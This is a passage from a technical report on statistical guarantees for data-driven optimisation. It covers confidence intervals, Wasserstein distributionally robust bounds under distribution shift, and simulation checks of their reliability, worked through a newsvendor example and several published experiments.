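$$\sum_{i=1}^N(Np_i-1)^2\le 3.84,$$

where 3.84 is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, or $1.96^2$. The upper end of the interval is the smallest worst-case loss over these weights, and the lower end is the smallest best-case loss. For a fixed decision, the worst case has a closed form as long as no weight becomes negative:

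$$\max_p\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,\ell(x,\xi_i)=\hat J(x)+1.96\,\frac{s(x)}{\sqrt N}.$$

For 100 days and an order of 80, the worst weights are about a third higher for days with a loss of 80 and a third lower for days without loss. The expected loss rises by 4.5, as before. For the newsvendor, the order of 80 also minimises the variance of the loss, so robustness hardly changes the order. In other problems the method favours decisions with less variable losses.

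The interval contains $J^*$ if one of these distributions has an optimal loss equal to $J^*$, even though none of them equals a continuous source. Duchi and co-authors prove that the probability of this tends to 95% if the best decision is unique, its loss has positive variance, and the loss is Lipschitz in the decision with a constant that has a finite second moment. For an upper bound alone, replacing 3.84 with 2.71 gives 95% one-sided coverage. The interval requires no variance estimate, and its lower end cannot be negative if losses are nonnegative. The lower end is harder to compute than the upper end because minimising over weights and decisions together isn't a convex problem. Fixing the ERM decision and minimising over the weights alone gives the same large-sample coverage.

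Coverage in finite samples can be far from its limit. In their simulation of a newsvendor with 20 items, the following shares of nominal 95% intervals contained the optimal loss:

| Observations | Reweighting | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.1% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 94.9% |

Duchi and co-authors attribute the shortfall to optimism that the robust upper end doesn't fully remove. With heavy-tailed losses, the method needed about 100,000 observations to reach 94%, because reweighting can't add large losses that the sample lacks.

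Two alternatives avoid the assumption that the best decision is unique. Subsampling estimates the distribution of the error by re-solving the problem on many small subsets of the data. *Statistical Inference for Scenario-Based Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to the optimal value of a fermentation process, but notes that the theory doesn't determine how large the subsets should be for a given sample. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla instead construct a confidence set for the optimal decision. They compute a reference decision on one half of the data and keep every decision whose average loss on the other half is not clearly higher. In large samples, this set contains each optimal decision with at least the stated probability, however many parameters the decision has. It can be larger than a conventional confidence region, because the comparison uses only half the data, and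 it may consist of several separate pieces.

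## Extending both bounds to a changed distribution

The intervals so far cover the expected loss under the source distribution $P$. Suppose the newsvendor moves to a busier street, where demand follows a deployment distribution $Q$. The old sales records contain no information about how $Q$ differs from $P$, but both families of bounds can be extended to $Q$ if the newsvendor supplies an upper limit $s$ on the distance $W(P,Q)$. Let $J_Q(x)$ be the expected loss of a decision $x$ under $Q$, and $J_Q^*$ the smallest such loss over all allowed decisions.

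### Adding the distance to the radius

The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, because carrying earth from one pile to another by way of a third never takes less work than the best direct plan. If the ball of radius $\rho$ around the sample contains $P$, then

$$W(Q,\hat P_N)\;\le\;W(Q,P)+W(P,\hat P_N)\;\le\;s+\rho .$$

So a ball of radius $\rho+s$ contains $Q$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, and the earlier proofs go through with $Q$ in place of $P$. The robust certificate at radius $\rho+s$ is an upper bound on the robust decision's expected loss under $Q$. The ERM interval becomes

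$$\hat J^*-L(\rho+s)\;\le\;J_Q^*\;\le\;J_Q(\hat x)\;\le\;\hat J^*+L(\rho+s),$$

which is wider by $Ls$ on each side. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues prove this for the satisficing decision at any tolerance. The upper end then rises by $k_\tau s$, which is at most $Ls$. The confidence level does not change, since $s$ is a fixed number, and the bounds hold for every $Q$ within distance $s$ at once.

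The ball must also allow for every demand that can occur in deployment. Suppose demand on the new street can reach 105. The radius $\rho$ still follows from the old range of 0 to 100, but the worst case is now taken over demands up to 105. The table gives both intervals for the optimal loss with 100 evenly spread observations.

| Method | $Q=P$ | $Q$ within distance 5 of $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical minimum plus or minus $L$ times the radius | −14.3 to 94.3 | −34.3 to 114.3 |
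| Best-case value and robust certificate | 11.4 to 59.6 | 6.4 to 67.6 |

The certificate rises by 8, of which 3 comes from the longer range and 5 from the larger radius. At these radii, the highest demands in the worst distribution are already at the cap, so each further unit of radius adds 1 to the loss instead of 4.

Enlarging the DRO ball to cover the shift raises the DRO certificate by at most $L$ per unit of radius, and, as shown earlier, the certificate is never above the satisficing bound at the same radius. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that satisficing has an advantage because it only adds a multiple of the distance, while DRO's worst case gets worse as its ball grows. Satisficing is still convenient in that its decision does not depend on $s$.

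In high dimensions, most of the radius $\rho+s$ is needed to contain $P$. Azizian and colleagues' theorem for type 2 balls avoids this. With high probability, the robust value at a total radius $\rho$ bounds the expected loss under every $Q$ whose type 2 distance from $P$ is at most $\sqrt{\rho(\rho-\rho_N)}$, where $\rho_N$ shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. If $\rho=5$ and $\rho_N=1$, the bound holds for shifts of up to about 4.5. The conditions given earlier still apply, and the user still cannot compute $\rho_N$ from the data.

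### All demand up by five units

Now let every demand rise by 5 units, so that $Q$ is uniform between 5 and 105. The distance from $P$ is exactly 5. Ordering 80 on the new street costs as much as ordering 75 on the old one, so

$$J_Q(80)=J(75)=40+\frac{25}{40}=40.625 .$$

The true loss rises by 0.625, while the certified rise is $Ls=20$, 32 times as much. An order of 80 leaves copies over on four days out of five, and the savings on those days almost cancel the extra shortage costs on the others. The 0.625 comes from the few days when the change pushes demand past the order.

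The bound also has to cover more harmful changes at the same distance. If demand has no upper limit, the worst one raises the loss by the full 20. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves the corresponding result for losses that need not be convex, if they reach their steepest slope for distant data. If demand cannot exceed 105, the worst distribution for an order of 80 moves all demands above 73 to 105, which raises the loss by 18.8.

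The table compares the order of 80 with an order of 95, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss over this ball. All three changed distributions are at distance 5 from $P$.

| Demand in deployment | Order 80 | Order 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| Every demand 5 higher | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| Uniform between 10 and 90 | 33.1 | 45.0 |
| All demands above 73 moved to 105 | 58.8 | 53.5 |

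The robust order costs less than the ERM order only in the last row. It costs more even when demand does rise, because it is sized for a jump in the highest demands that doesn't happen.

For other decisions the allowance of 20 is exact. A newsvendor who orders nothing loses 4 per copy demanded, so if demand rises by five copies a day, the loss rises by 20.

### Bounds on the optimal worst-case loss

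If the newsvendor does not know which change will occur, the natural target is the optimal worst-case loss $J^*_s$, the smallest worst-case expected loss that any decision can achieve over the ball of radius $s$ around $P$. Assuming again that the sample is within $\rho$ of $P$, the newsvendor can bound $J^*_s$ on both sides by solving the robust problem twice.

1. Any distribution within $s-\rho$ of the sample is within $s$ of $P$, by the triangle inequality. This requires $s>\rho$.
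2. Any distribution within $s$ of $P$ is within $s+\rho$ of the sample.
3. A larger set of distributions has a worst case at least as high, for every decision. Minimising over decisions preserves the order, so

$$\hat J^*_{s-\rho}\;\le\;J^*_s\;\le\;\hat J^*_{s+\rho}.$$

The upper bound also covers the worst expected loss that the decision solving the second problem can have over the ball around $P$. The two radii differ by $2\rho$ and the certificate grows by at most $L$ per unit of radius, so the interval is at most $2L\rho$ wide, and its width shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

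If $s$ is smaller than $\rho$, the first step fails, but we can use the best-case value in place of the first robust problem. Mixing $P$ and the sample in proportions $1-s/\rho$ and $s/\rho$ gives a distribution within $s$ of $P$ and within $\rho-s$ of the sample. The mixture's optimal loss lies between the best-case value at radius $\rho-s$ and $J^*_s$.

ERM alone also gives an interval for the optimal worst-case loss $J^*_s$. Since $J^*_s$ lies between $J^*$ and $J^*+Ls$, it also lies between $\hat J^*-L\rho$ and $\hat J^*+L(\rho+s)$. The width of this interval is $2L\rho+Ls$, and the $Ls$ term does not shrink with more observations. The table uses $s=5$, demand in deployment between 0 and 105, and evenly spread observations.

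| Observations | Robust problems | ERM interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.2 to 67.6 | −14.3 to 114.3 |
| 1,000 | 42.8 to 58.3 | 22.8 to 77.2 |
| 10,000 | 52.6 to 55.4 | 34.6 to 65.4 |
| Limit | 54 | 40 to 60 |

The exception is a loss for which $J^*_s=J^*+Ls$ exactly, such as the newsvendor's with unlimited demand. The user can then centre the ERM interval on $\hat J^*+Ls$ with a margin of $L\rho$, so its width also shrinks to zero with $\rho$.

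In high dimensions the robust interval narrows slowly as $N$ grows, because $\rho$ must be large enough for the ball around the sample to contain $P$. The 2026 follow-up by Li and colleagues compares the worst expected loss over a ball around the sample with the worst expected loss over a ball of the same radius around $P$. It bounds the difference for all decisions at once by a margin that shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. But the constants are large. One term is $48LD/\sqrt N$, where $D$ is the diameter of the data's range, and this term is 2,016 for the newsvendor with 100 observations.

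### What held-out data can contribute

Intervals from held-out data, batches or uniform bounds estimate expected losses under $P$, the distribution that produced the data. For an order of 80 and 100 held-out days, the normal interval is about $40\pm4.5$. It is the same whether demand later rises by 5 units, which gives a loss of 40.6, or moves to the worst distribution, which gives a loss of 58.8. On their own, these intervals therefore provide no information about the loss in deployment, even with more data from $P$.

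Held-out data become useful once the newsvendor supplies $s$, and the simplest way to use them is to add $Ls$ to the upper end of a held-out interval. With 100 held-out days and an order of 95, the average loss is 45.6 and the margin is 5.5, so the bound is about $45.6+5.5+20=71.1$.

The dual of the robust problem gives a better bound. For a fixed decision and a fixed multiplier $\lambda$,

$$J_Q(x)\;\le\;\lambda s+\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sup_{\zeta\in\Xi}\bigl\{\ell(x,\zeta)-\lambda\lvert\xi-\zeta\rvert\bigr\}\Bigr]\qquad\text{whenever } W(P,Q)\le s .$$

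The expectation on the right is the mean of a quantity the newsvendor can calculate for each held-out day, so an ordinary interval for a mean applies. With $\lambda=1$, the daily values average 49 and have a standard deviation of 24, which gives a margin of 4.7. The bound is $5+49+4.7=58.7$. It does not require a containment radius, and for this order it is below the 67.6 from the ball. The newsvendor must choose the order and the multiplier before looking at the held-out days, for example by solving the robust problem on the other half of the data.

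### Regret under a shift

The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues asks how much worse a decision does in deployment than the best decision for that environment. For ERM they prove that, with high probability,

$$J_Q(\hat x)-J_Q^*\;\le\;L\,W(P,Q)+\bigl(J^*-J_Q^*\bigr)+e_N ,$$

where $e_N$ is a sampling error of order $N^{-1/2}$. The first term covers the move from $P$ to $Q$. The second, which they call the environment gap, is the difference between the two optimal losses, and it can have either sign. It is itself at most $L\,W(P,Q)$, so the regret is at most $2L\,W(P,Q)+e_N$. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* proves a result of this kind for a finite set of decisions and leaves open a similar bound for mixed-integer sets.

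Li and colleagues show with an example that the coefficient $L$ cannot be smaller in general. The loss is $|1-xz|$ with a decision $x$ between 0 and 1, and every source observation equals 1. ERM chooses $x=1$ and has zero loss under the source. In deployment its loss is the average of $|1-z|$, which equals the distance from $Q$ to the source. If every deployment observation is 3, the distance is 2 and ERM has a loss of 2, while a decision of $1/3$ would have zero loss.

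They bound the regret of the two robust methods in the same way, and both bounds include the environment gap and a sampling error.

- *Wasserstein DRO with radius $r$.* The shift term is $L$ times the part of the distance beyond the ball, $W(P,Q)-r$, or zero if the ball around $P$ covers $Q$. The price is a penalty equal to the worst-case rise, over a ball of radius $r$, in the loss of the best source decision.
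- *Satisficing with tolerance $\varepsilon$ added to the empirical minimum.* The shift term is $k_\tau W(P,Q)$, and the penalty is $\varepsilon$.

In the example, DRO with any radius below 1 also chooses $x=1$, so it does no better than ERM. Satisficing chooses $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, its loss is 0.2 if all deployment data are at 3. If the distribution doesn't change, its loss is 0.6, while ERM's is 0.

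The better method depends on what the user knows about the change. If the user knows only its size, DRO can use that size as its radius, and its shift term disappears. For satisficing, Li and colleagues set the target to the ERM decision's worst loss over the same ball. The two penalties are then equal up to sampling error, but satisficing still has its shift term, so DRO is preferable in this case.

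Suppose the user knows the direction of the change, such as "demand goes up", and guesses its size. The DRO radius is the distance to the guessed distribution, and the satisficing target is the ERM decision's loss under it. Satisficing now has the smaller penalty, because DRO also protects against changes in every other direction. Satisficing also has the smaller shift term if the guessed distance is at most a fraction $1-k_\tau/L$ of the true one, which is half when $L=4$ and the fragility $k_\tau$ is 2. If the guess is too high, DRO has the smaller shift term but the larger penalty, so the theory doesn't determine which method is better. If the known direction happens to be the worst one, the comparison favours DRO unless the guess is far too low.

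These results compare upper bounds, but a smaller bound can go with a larger loss. This happens in the newsvendor problem when all demand rises by 5 units. Suppose the newsvendor knows $P$ exactly and guesses the change correctly.

| Method | Order | Bound on the regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80 | 20.0 | 0.6 |
| Wasserstein DRO, radius 5 | 95 | 18.8 | 2.5 |
| Satisficing, target 40.625 | 81 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

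DRO has the lowest bound but the highest regret. All three bounds are far above the regrets, and a newsvendor who knew this much about the change could order 85 and have zero regret.

Li and colleagues measure the losses directly in simulations with two products. Demand is normally distributed, overage costs are 1, shortage costs are 3 and 5, and total capacity is 105 units. The robust methods consider only shifts in the mean, since with unrestricted shifts the robust newsvendor problem reduces to ERM. Across shifts of known size in 500 random directions, DRO did better overall than satisficing, which did worse than ERM. DRO's gains over ERM came from directions that raised demand for the product with the higher shortage cost.

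When the methods were given the direction of the shift and it favoured that product, satisficing could beat DRO if the guessed size of the shift was far too small, and DRO did better if the guess was too large. When demand rose mainly for the cheaper product, both methods became worse than ERM as the guess grew, and satisficing did so more quickly.

In a test with ten stores and rising demand, the results also depended on costs. Emergency orders cost 30 per unit. When advance orders cost 5 per unit, satisficing was cheaper than DRO if the guess was far too low, and DRO overstocked heavily if the guess was too high. When advance orders cost 20, DRO did better than satisficing at high guesses.

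### Bounded changes to every input

In some settings the change affects each data point by a limited amount. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone makes so that a model fails, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. If nobody can move any data point by more than $\delta$, the possible deployment distributions form a Wasserstein ball of type infinity. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst expected loss over this ball around any distribution $P$ is an ordinary average,

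$$\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sup_{\lVert w\rVert\le\delta}\ell(x,\xi+w)\Bigr],$$

which is the quantity that adversarial training of neural networks minimises on the sample. Each data point moves to its own worst position. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality for continuous losses and adds that the worst case is never higher than over a ball of the same radius for a lower type of distance. The reason is that the average distance moved cannot exceed the largest.

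For the newsvendor with an order of 80 and $\delta=5$, the worst change raises every demand above 77 by 5 and lowers the others by 5, or to 0 if they are below 5. The expected loss is then 48.1, which is 8.1 above the loss without a change. The increase is 18.8 for the type 1 ball, in which a few demands can move a long way. A type 1 allowance of $s=\delta$ is therefore valid against perturbations of size $\delta$, but larger than the newsvendor needs.

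The Lipschitz bounds do not apply when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, because the jump means no finite $L$ exists. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of failure without a Lipschitz constant. The method applies to decisions that solve a convex optimisation problem with penalties for violated constraints, such as fitting a band that should contain most of the data.

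1. Choose a region of possible changes around each data point, such as a ball of radius $R$.
2. Fit the decision to the data, with or without protection against changes.
3. Count the observations whose region contains a failure, together with those that lie exactly on the boundary of a constraint. This count is the adversarial complexity.
4. Convert the count into an upper bound on the probability that a new observation's region contains a failure. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, needs no extra test data and does not require knowing $P$.

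A further theorem shows that if $W(P,Q)\le s$, the probability of failure under $Q$ is at most the bound from step 4 plus $s/R$. Turning $P$ into $Q$ moves the mass an average distance of at most $s$, so by Markov's inequality at most a share $s/R$ of it moves further than $R$. The rest stays inside its regions, which the count already covers.

In the newsvendor problem, the bound on the probability that demand reaches 80 after a shift of at most 5 is $(20+R)/100+5/R$ when the true source probabilities replace the estimate from step 4. It is smallest at $R\approx22.4$, where it equals 64.7%. The exact worst case over the ball is the 51.6% found earlier, and if every demand rises by 5, the probability is only 25%.

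Campi and colleagues test the theorem on the smallest convex set that contains 500 random points from a disk of radius 1. For shifts of at most 0.001, they try 30 values of $R$ and split the error probability equally among them. The best bound on the probability that a new point falls outside the set is 20.9%, with 99.9% confidence. Under the most harmful shift they constructed, the true probability is 11.8%.

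### Where a value of $s$ could come from

All of these bounds require a limit on how much the distribution changes, and Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. The value of that limit has to come from outside the source sample.

A newsvendor could set the radius using data from deployment, but would then gain nothing from the old records. After 100 days on the new street, a ball of radius 14.3 around the new demands contains $Q$ with 95% confidence. To cover $Q$ with a ball around the old sample instead, the newsvendor would have to add the distance between the two samples to this radius.

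Deployment data may lack labels, as when a hospital has thousands of new scans but no diagnoses for them. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that only the distribution of inputs changes, while the relation between input and label stays the same. The shift distance is then a distance between input distributions, so unlabelled inputs are enough to compute a confidence bound on it. The method multiplies that bound by a proven limit on how fast the network's loss can change with the input. For scans with thousands of pixels, however, the sample distance converges so slowly that the confidence bound will be large even if the distribution has not changed.

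Past changes can also be used to choose $s$. A distributor that has moved 19 shops, and has long records from before and after each move, can set $s$ to the largest of the 19 distances. By the ranking argument behind split-conformal calibration, it can then be 95% confident that the next move's distance is at most $s$, unless that move is of a new kind, for example to an airport.

In an aircraft experiment with NASA, Campi and colleagues fit a band for the lift coefficient to 1,350 points from 12 flights. They set the size of the regions using studies of past variation between nominally identical flights. Without protection, their upper bound on the probability that a region extends outside the band was 12.0%. Protecting the fit widened the band by 18% and lowered the bound to 2.9%. On four new flights, 1.9% of points fell outside the unprotected band and 0.3% outside the protected one.

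Sometimes the way the data arise limits how far each input can move. If a sensor is accurate to within 5 units, no reading moves further than that, so the tighter bounds for changes to every input apply.

Errors in the source sample need separate treatment, because $s$ describes only what happens after the data are collected. If someone types 9,000 instead of 90 in one of 100 sales records, the empirical distribution moves by 89.1, and adding that to the radius would make any bound too loose to be useful. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, let an adversary replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data with arbitrary points, then use robust estimates of averages to solve the distributionally robust problem for the clean source. For linear prediction with a convex Lipschitz loss, the error in the optimal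 worst-case loss is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, given roughly $d/\epsilon$ observations in $d$ dimensions.

A newsvendor without this information can instead find the largest $s$ at which the bound is still acceptable. The bounds for all values of $s$ hold simultaneously whenever the ball of radius $\rho$ contains $P$, so trying many values does not reduce the confidence level. With 10,000 evenly spread observations, the bound for an order of 95 is $50.4+s$ once $s$ is at least 2. If the newsvendor can accept an average loss of 60 a day, then with 95% confidence the order stays within that limit for every distribution of demand between 0 and 105 that lies within 9.6 of the old one.

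## Checking reliability and width by simulation

A newsvendor cannot check whether a reported bound is true, because the expected loss depends on an unknown distribution. In a simulation, the tester chooses the distribution and can count how often the bound holds. This check matters most when cross-validation or the bootstrap sets the radius, since neither has a finite-sample guarantee. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about any radius chosen heuristically. The bound then covers every distribution in the ball, but the ball is not guaranteed to contain the true distribution with high probability.

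### The procedure

1. Choose a source distribution $P$ under which the expected loss of any decision is computable, a sample size $N$ and a target reliability, such as 95%.
2. Draw a sample of $N$ observations and run the whole method on it, including any cross-validation or bootstrap. The method must not use $P$.
3. Record four results:
   - *containment*, meaning whether the ball contains $P$;
   - *reliability*, meaning whether each bound holds for the quantity it is supposed to bound;
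   - *width*, or for an upper bound its excess over the expected loss of the chosen decision;
   - *the loss of the decision*, with its regret.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh samples, and report the share of runs in which each claim held and the average of the other results.
5. Repeat everything for other sources and sample sizes. Include a source with rare large losses and, if the bound is supposed to cover a change in the distribution, some changed distributions.

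One run has demands of 12, 35, 48, 71 and 90, a radius of 5 and no cap on demand in the ball. The distance from the sample to the source is the area between their cumulative curves. Between 12 and 35, for example, the sample's curve is flat at 0.2 and the source's curve crosses it at a demand of 20, leaving two triangles with a combined area of 1.445. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) also computes one-dimensional distances by splitting each interval where the curves cross. The total area is 5.34, which is more than the radius, so the ball does not contain the source. Ordering 71 has an expected loss of 42.0 and a regret of 2.0. The certificate is 58.8, so it holds with an excess of 16.8.

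The table gives the results for many runs with 100 demands.

| Radius | Ball contains the source | Certificate holds | Average certificate | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36% | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | about 1% | 95% | 44.4 | 0.4 |
| 5.8 | 95% | practically 100% | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| 13.6 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 93.9 | 0.4 |

A tester who recorded only containment would reject the radius of 1.2, although its certificate meets the 95% target and is 18 lower than the one in the next row. The regret is the same in every row because the radius doesn't affect the order when demand has no cap.

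For a two-sided interval, the tester should count the misses at each end separately. Suppose the newsvendor reports the empirical minimum plus or minus 4.7. The upper end is below the expected loss of the order in 5% of samples, and the lower end is above the optimal loss in 1% to 2%. The interval covers both quantities in about 94% of samples, and most of the misses are at the upper end, where they cost the newsvendor money.

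The tester also needs an accurate value of the expected loss. The newsvendor problem has a formula for it, but in other problems the tester has to average the loss over fresh observations, and the number of observations affects the measured reliability. At a radius of 1.2, the certificate is at least as high as the average loss over 1,000 fresh days in about 94% of runs. With 100 fresh days this falls to about 88%, because noise in the average pulls the measured rate towards one half.

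Some methods are designed to target such an average. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects a radius at which the robust objective covers the average loss in at least 90% of validation batches. It solves for a new decision at every candidate radius, which avoids assuming that coverage rises steadily with the radius. It distinguishes this coverage from coverage of the expected loss and from containment.

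The records also help to find programming errors. The certificate provably holds whenever the ball contains the source, so a run in which it fails despite this points to a mistake in the code. Guo checked 1,714,585 inequalities of this kind on stored results, and all held within the numerical tolerance. Such checks test the implementation but cannot correct an inaccurate distance.

### How many runs

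If a bound holds in a share $c$ of $n$ independent runs, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}} .$$

At a rate of 95%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for 100 runs, 1.5 for 200 and 0.2 for 10,000. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction*, the protocol of a simulation study with transplant data, plans 1,500 runs to get a standard error of about 0.6 points. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed published simulation studies and found 87 that reported their number of runs, most often 500 or 1,000. Only four of these justified the number. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* recommends reporting the standard error next to each estimate, or at least the largest one across all settings.

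The formula misleadingly gives an error of zero when every run succeeds. A bound that fails in 1.5% of samples has about a 5% chance of no failures in 200 runs. So 200 successes out of 200 show only that the reliability is probably above 98.5%.

Comparing methods takes fewer runs if they all receive the same samples. Guo pairs the methods this way, so an unlucky sample affects all of them and its effect largely cancels in the differences.

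### The portfolio experiment of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulate a market with ten assets. The first has the lowest expected return and risk, the tenth has the highest of both, and all ten share a common risk factor. The investor minimises the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. The samples contain 30, 300 or 3,000 yearly returns, with 200 runs for each size. Returns are normally distributed, so a formula gives the true value of the objective for every portfolio.

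Unlike in the newsvendor problem, the Lipschitz constant here depends on the decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a distance that adds up the changes in all ten returns, and with this distance the constant is 51 times the largest portfolio weight. Each unit of radius therefore adds 5.1 to the certificate for an equal split across the assets and 51 for a portfolio with everything in one asset. They prove that the robust portfolio approaches the equal split as the radius grows, and the simulated portfolios do too.

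The radius affects the loss and the reliability differently:

- *Loss.* As the radius increases from zero, the true objective first improves and then gets worse again beyond a critical radius. 
- *Reliability.* The share of runs in which the certificate holds never falls as the radius increases, and it rises sharply towards 100% near the critical radius.

Increasing the radius therefore improved the portfolio while the reliability was noticeably below 100%, and made it worse after that. They saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) similarly found, in 500 runs with a different portfolio model, that small to moderate radii gave the best results on new data, while larger ones gave higher reliability.

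Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then compare ways of choosing the radius. In one set of tests, they choose it to give a good portfolio, using either a single split of the data or five-fold cross-validation. The robust portfolios tended to perform better than those from ERM. The ERM objective was too optimistic, especially with few observations, while the robust certificates tended to be conservative. Compared with a single split, cross-validation improved the portfolios slightly and made the certificates considerably more reliable, but it took five times the computation. Choosing the radius to give a good portfolio can still make the certificates less reliable, even with the best possible radius, which they found using 200,000 extra observations that an investor would not have.

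In the other tests, they aim at a reliability of 90% or 75% and tune the radius with 50 bootstrap resamples. For ERM, they add a constant to the empirical minimum and tune that constant in the same way. The reliability of the ERM certificate closely matched both targets, whereas that of the Wasserstein certificate was noticeably higher. They suspect that the overlap between resamples biases the choice of radius. With 200 runs, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points at 90% and 3.1 at 75%, so small deviations from a target could be chance. In these tests, adding a tuned constant was enough to get a reliable certificate for the loss without solving a minimax problem.

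The selected radii shrank at a rate of about $N^{-1/2}$, whether they were chosen for a good portfolio or a reliable certificate. This rate agrees with the theory of smaller radii. It divides the radius by 10 when the sample grows a hundredfold, compared with only 1.6 at $N^{-1/10}$, the rate that guarantees containment in ten dimensions.

### Guo's tests of containment

Guo's newsvendor problem has the same costs as the one in this report, 1 for an unsold unit and 4 for a unit short. The tests cover five families of demand distributions, including heavy-tailed and contaminated ones, and five sample sizes from 20 to 500. Each combination is tested on 1,000 new problems, 25,000 in total. Some balls are centred on the sample, and others on a distribution that a model predicts from the sample. The target is 95% containment.

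| Centre and radius | Containment | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Model, learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Model, learned radius with conformal calibration | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Model, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The bootstrap radius misses the target by about four points. The conformal radius meets it, but the learned radius already did, so the calibration was not needed. Each unit of radius adds 4 to the certificate, so the conformal ball adds about 14 more than the bootstrap ball to the average loss under its own centre. The three model-based methods choose the same orders and therefore have the same regret. Their regret is higher than the first method's because the predicted distribution led to worse orders than the sample did.

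Representing a predictive model by a finite set of draws adds error. With a fixed radius, containment was 87.5% when Guo used as many draws as observations. It rose to 94.2% with ten times as many draws, still below the target.

The portfolio tests use five assets, 25 observations and 4,000 simulated problems.

| Centre and radius | Measured containment | Certificate holds | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
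| Sample, bootstrap radius | 0% | 100% | 0.029 |
| Model, learned radius | 80.9% | 100% | 0.130 |
| Model, learned radius with conformal calibration | 95.3% | 100% | 0.138 |
| Model, fixed radius | 100% | 100% | 1.119 |

Although the measured containment ranged from none to all, all four certificates held in every problem, so the test provides little evidence about which radius is best. Even the smallest radius was large enough for the certificate, and perhaps larger than necessary. The average regret was nearly the same for all four, about 0.0033.

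The containment column requires caution because, in five dimensions, Guo approximates the Wasserstein distance by adding a smoothing term and using 64 points. Guo reports that the solver met its strict convergence criterion for both centres in only 52% of the problems. Guo also compared the approximation with an exact method in 12 cases. In the 10 that converged, the approximation was off by 25% on average, with an average absolute error of 0.012. The learned and conformal radii differ by only 0.008, which is less than that error, so the increase from 80.9% to 95.3% is a result about the approximation and might look different for the true distance. Guo therefore makes no claim about exact containment in these tests.

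### Tests of the tuning parameters

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on their bound for quantile regression, with 30 covariates, a type 2 ball and samples of 10 to 10,000 observations. For each sample size $N$, they used 100 trials to find the radius that cross-validation selects, the radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 test observations, and the smallest radius whose certificate held in at least 95 trials. All three radii fell at a rate of about $N^{-1/2}$, as their theorem predicts.

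The test supports the theorem's rate but not its constant. At 10,000 observations, the formula gives a guaranteed radius above 20 at every quantile level, while the largest candidate radius was 2.

Their other tests show why a comparison should include a decision that ignores the data. When the type 1 ball measured distance by the largest coordinate difference, the penalty pushed the coefficients so close to zero that, in small samples, the loss was almost the same as with all coefficients at zero. Comparing only with standard quantile regression would not have revealed this.

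They also found that an estimate further from the correct value can have the lower loss. At a quantile level of 0.9 with 100 observations and a type 2 ball, the correct intercept was 6.41. The robust method estimated 7.63 and ordinary regularisation estimated 5.40, which is slightly closer. The robust method still had the lower test loss, because at this quantile level the loss penalises low estimates more than high ones. This is a reason to record a decision's loss rather than its distance from the best decision.

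Li and colleagues tested how sensitive Wasserstein DRO and satisficing are to their settings, using a regression with two coefficients. DRO beat ERM at radii below 0.24 and did best at about 0.215. Satisficing beat ERM at tolerances below 40% and did best at about 28.5%. A 15% error in the setting hurt DRO far more than satisficing. A radius 15% above the best one is about 0.247, where DRO does worse than ERM.

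Two features of the test limit the conclusions it supports. First, as noted earlier, both methods choose from the same set of models. They differ in that the radius matching a given tolerance changes slowly when the tolerance is large, so a given percentage error in the tolerance does less harm. Second, the coefficients change from 2 and −1 in the source to 1.8 and −0.9 in deployment. This favours robust methods, which shrink coefficients towards zero, and Li and colleagues say they chose such changes for this reason. If the coefficients had grown by 10% instead, shrinking them would have increased the error.

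These experiments do not test the two-sided interval. In a simulation of the newsvendor with 100 observations, the Lipschitz interval would hold in practically every run, but its width of 108.6 would make it useless. Its margin is 54.3, while a margin of 4.7 is enough for the upper end to hold in 95% of runs.

### How a check can mislead

**Tuning on the test data.** If the tester picks the radius after seeing which runs succeed, the measured reliability is at its target by construction. Suppose the newsvendor simulates 100 samples, computes the smallest valid radius for each and takes the 95th smallest of them. The certificate then holds in 95 of the 100 runs. On new samples it holds about 94% of the time on average, and less than 90% of the time for one tester in twenty. The smallest valid radius of Zhang and colleagues has this problem. So does the "oracle" radius in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein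 Distributionally Robust Control*, which is the 90th percentile of the distances in the same 1,000 runs used to measure its containment. Both serve as benchmarks, but a user could not apply either in practice. A rate exactly on target in every setting is a sign of this problem. To avoid it, the tester should fix the radius, or the rule that computes it, and then draw new samples.

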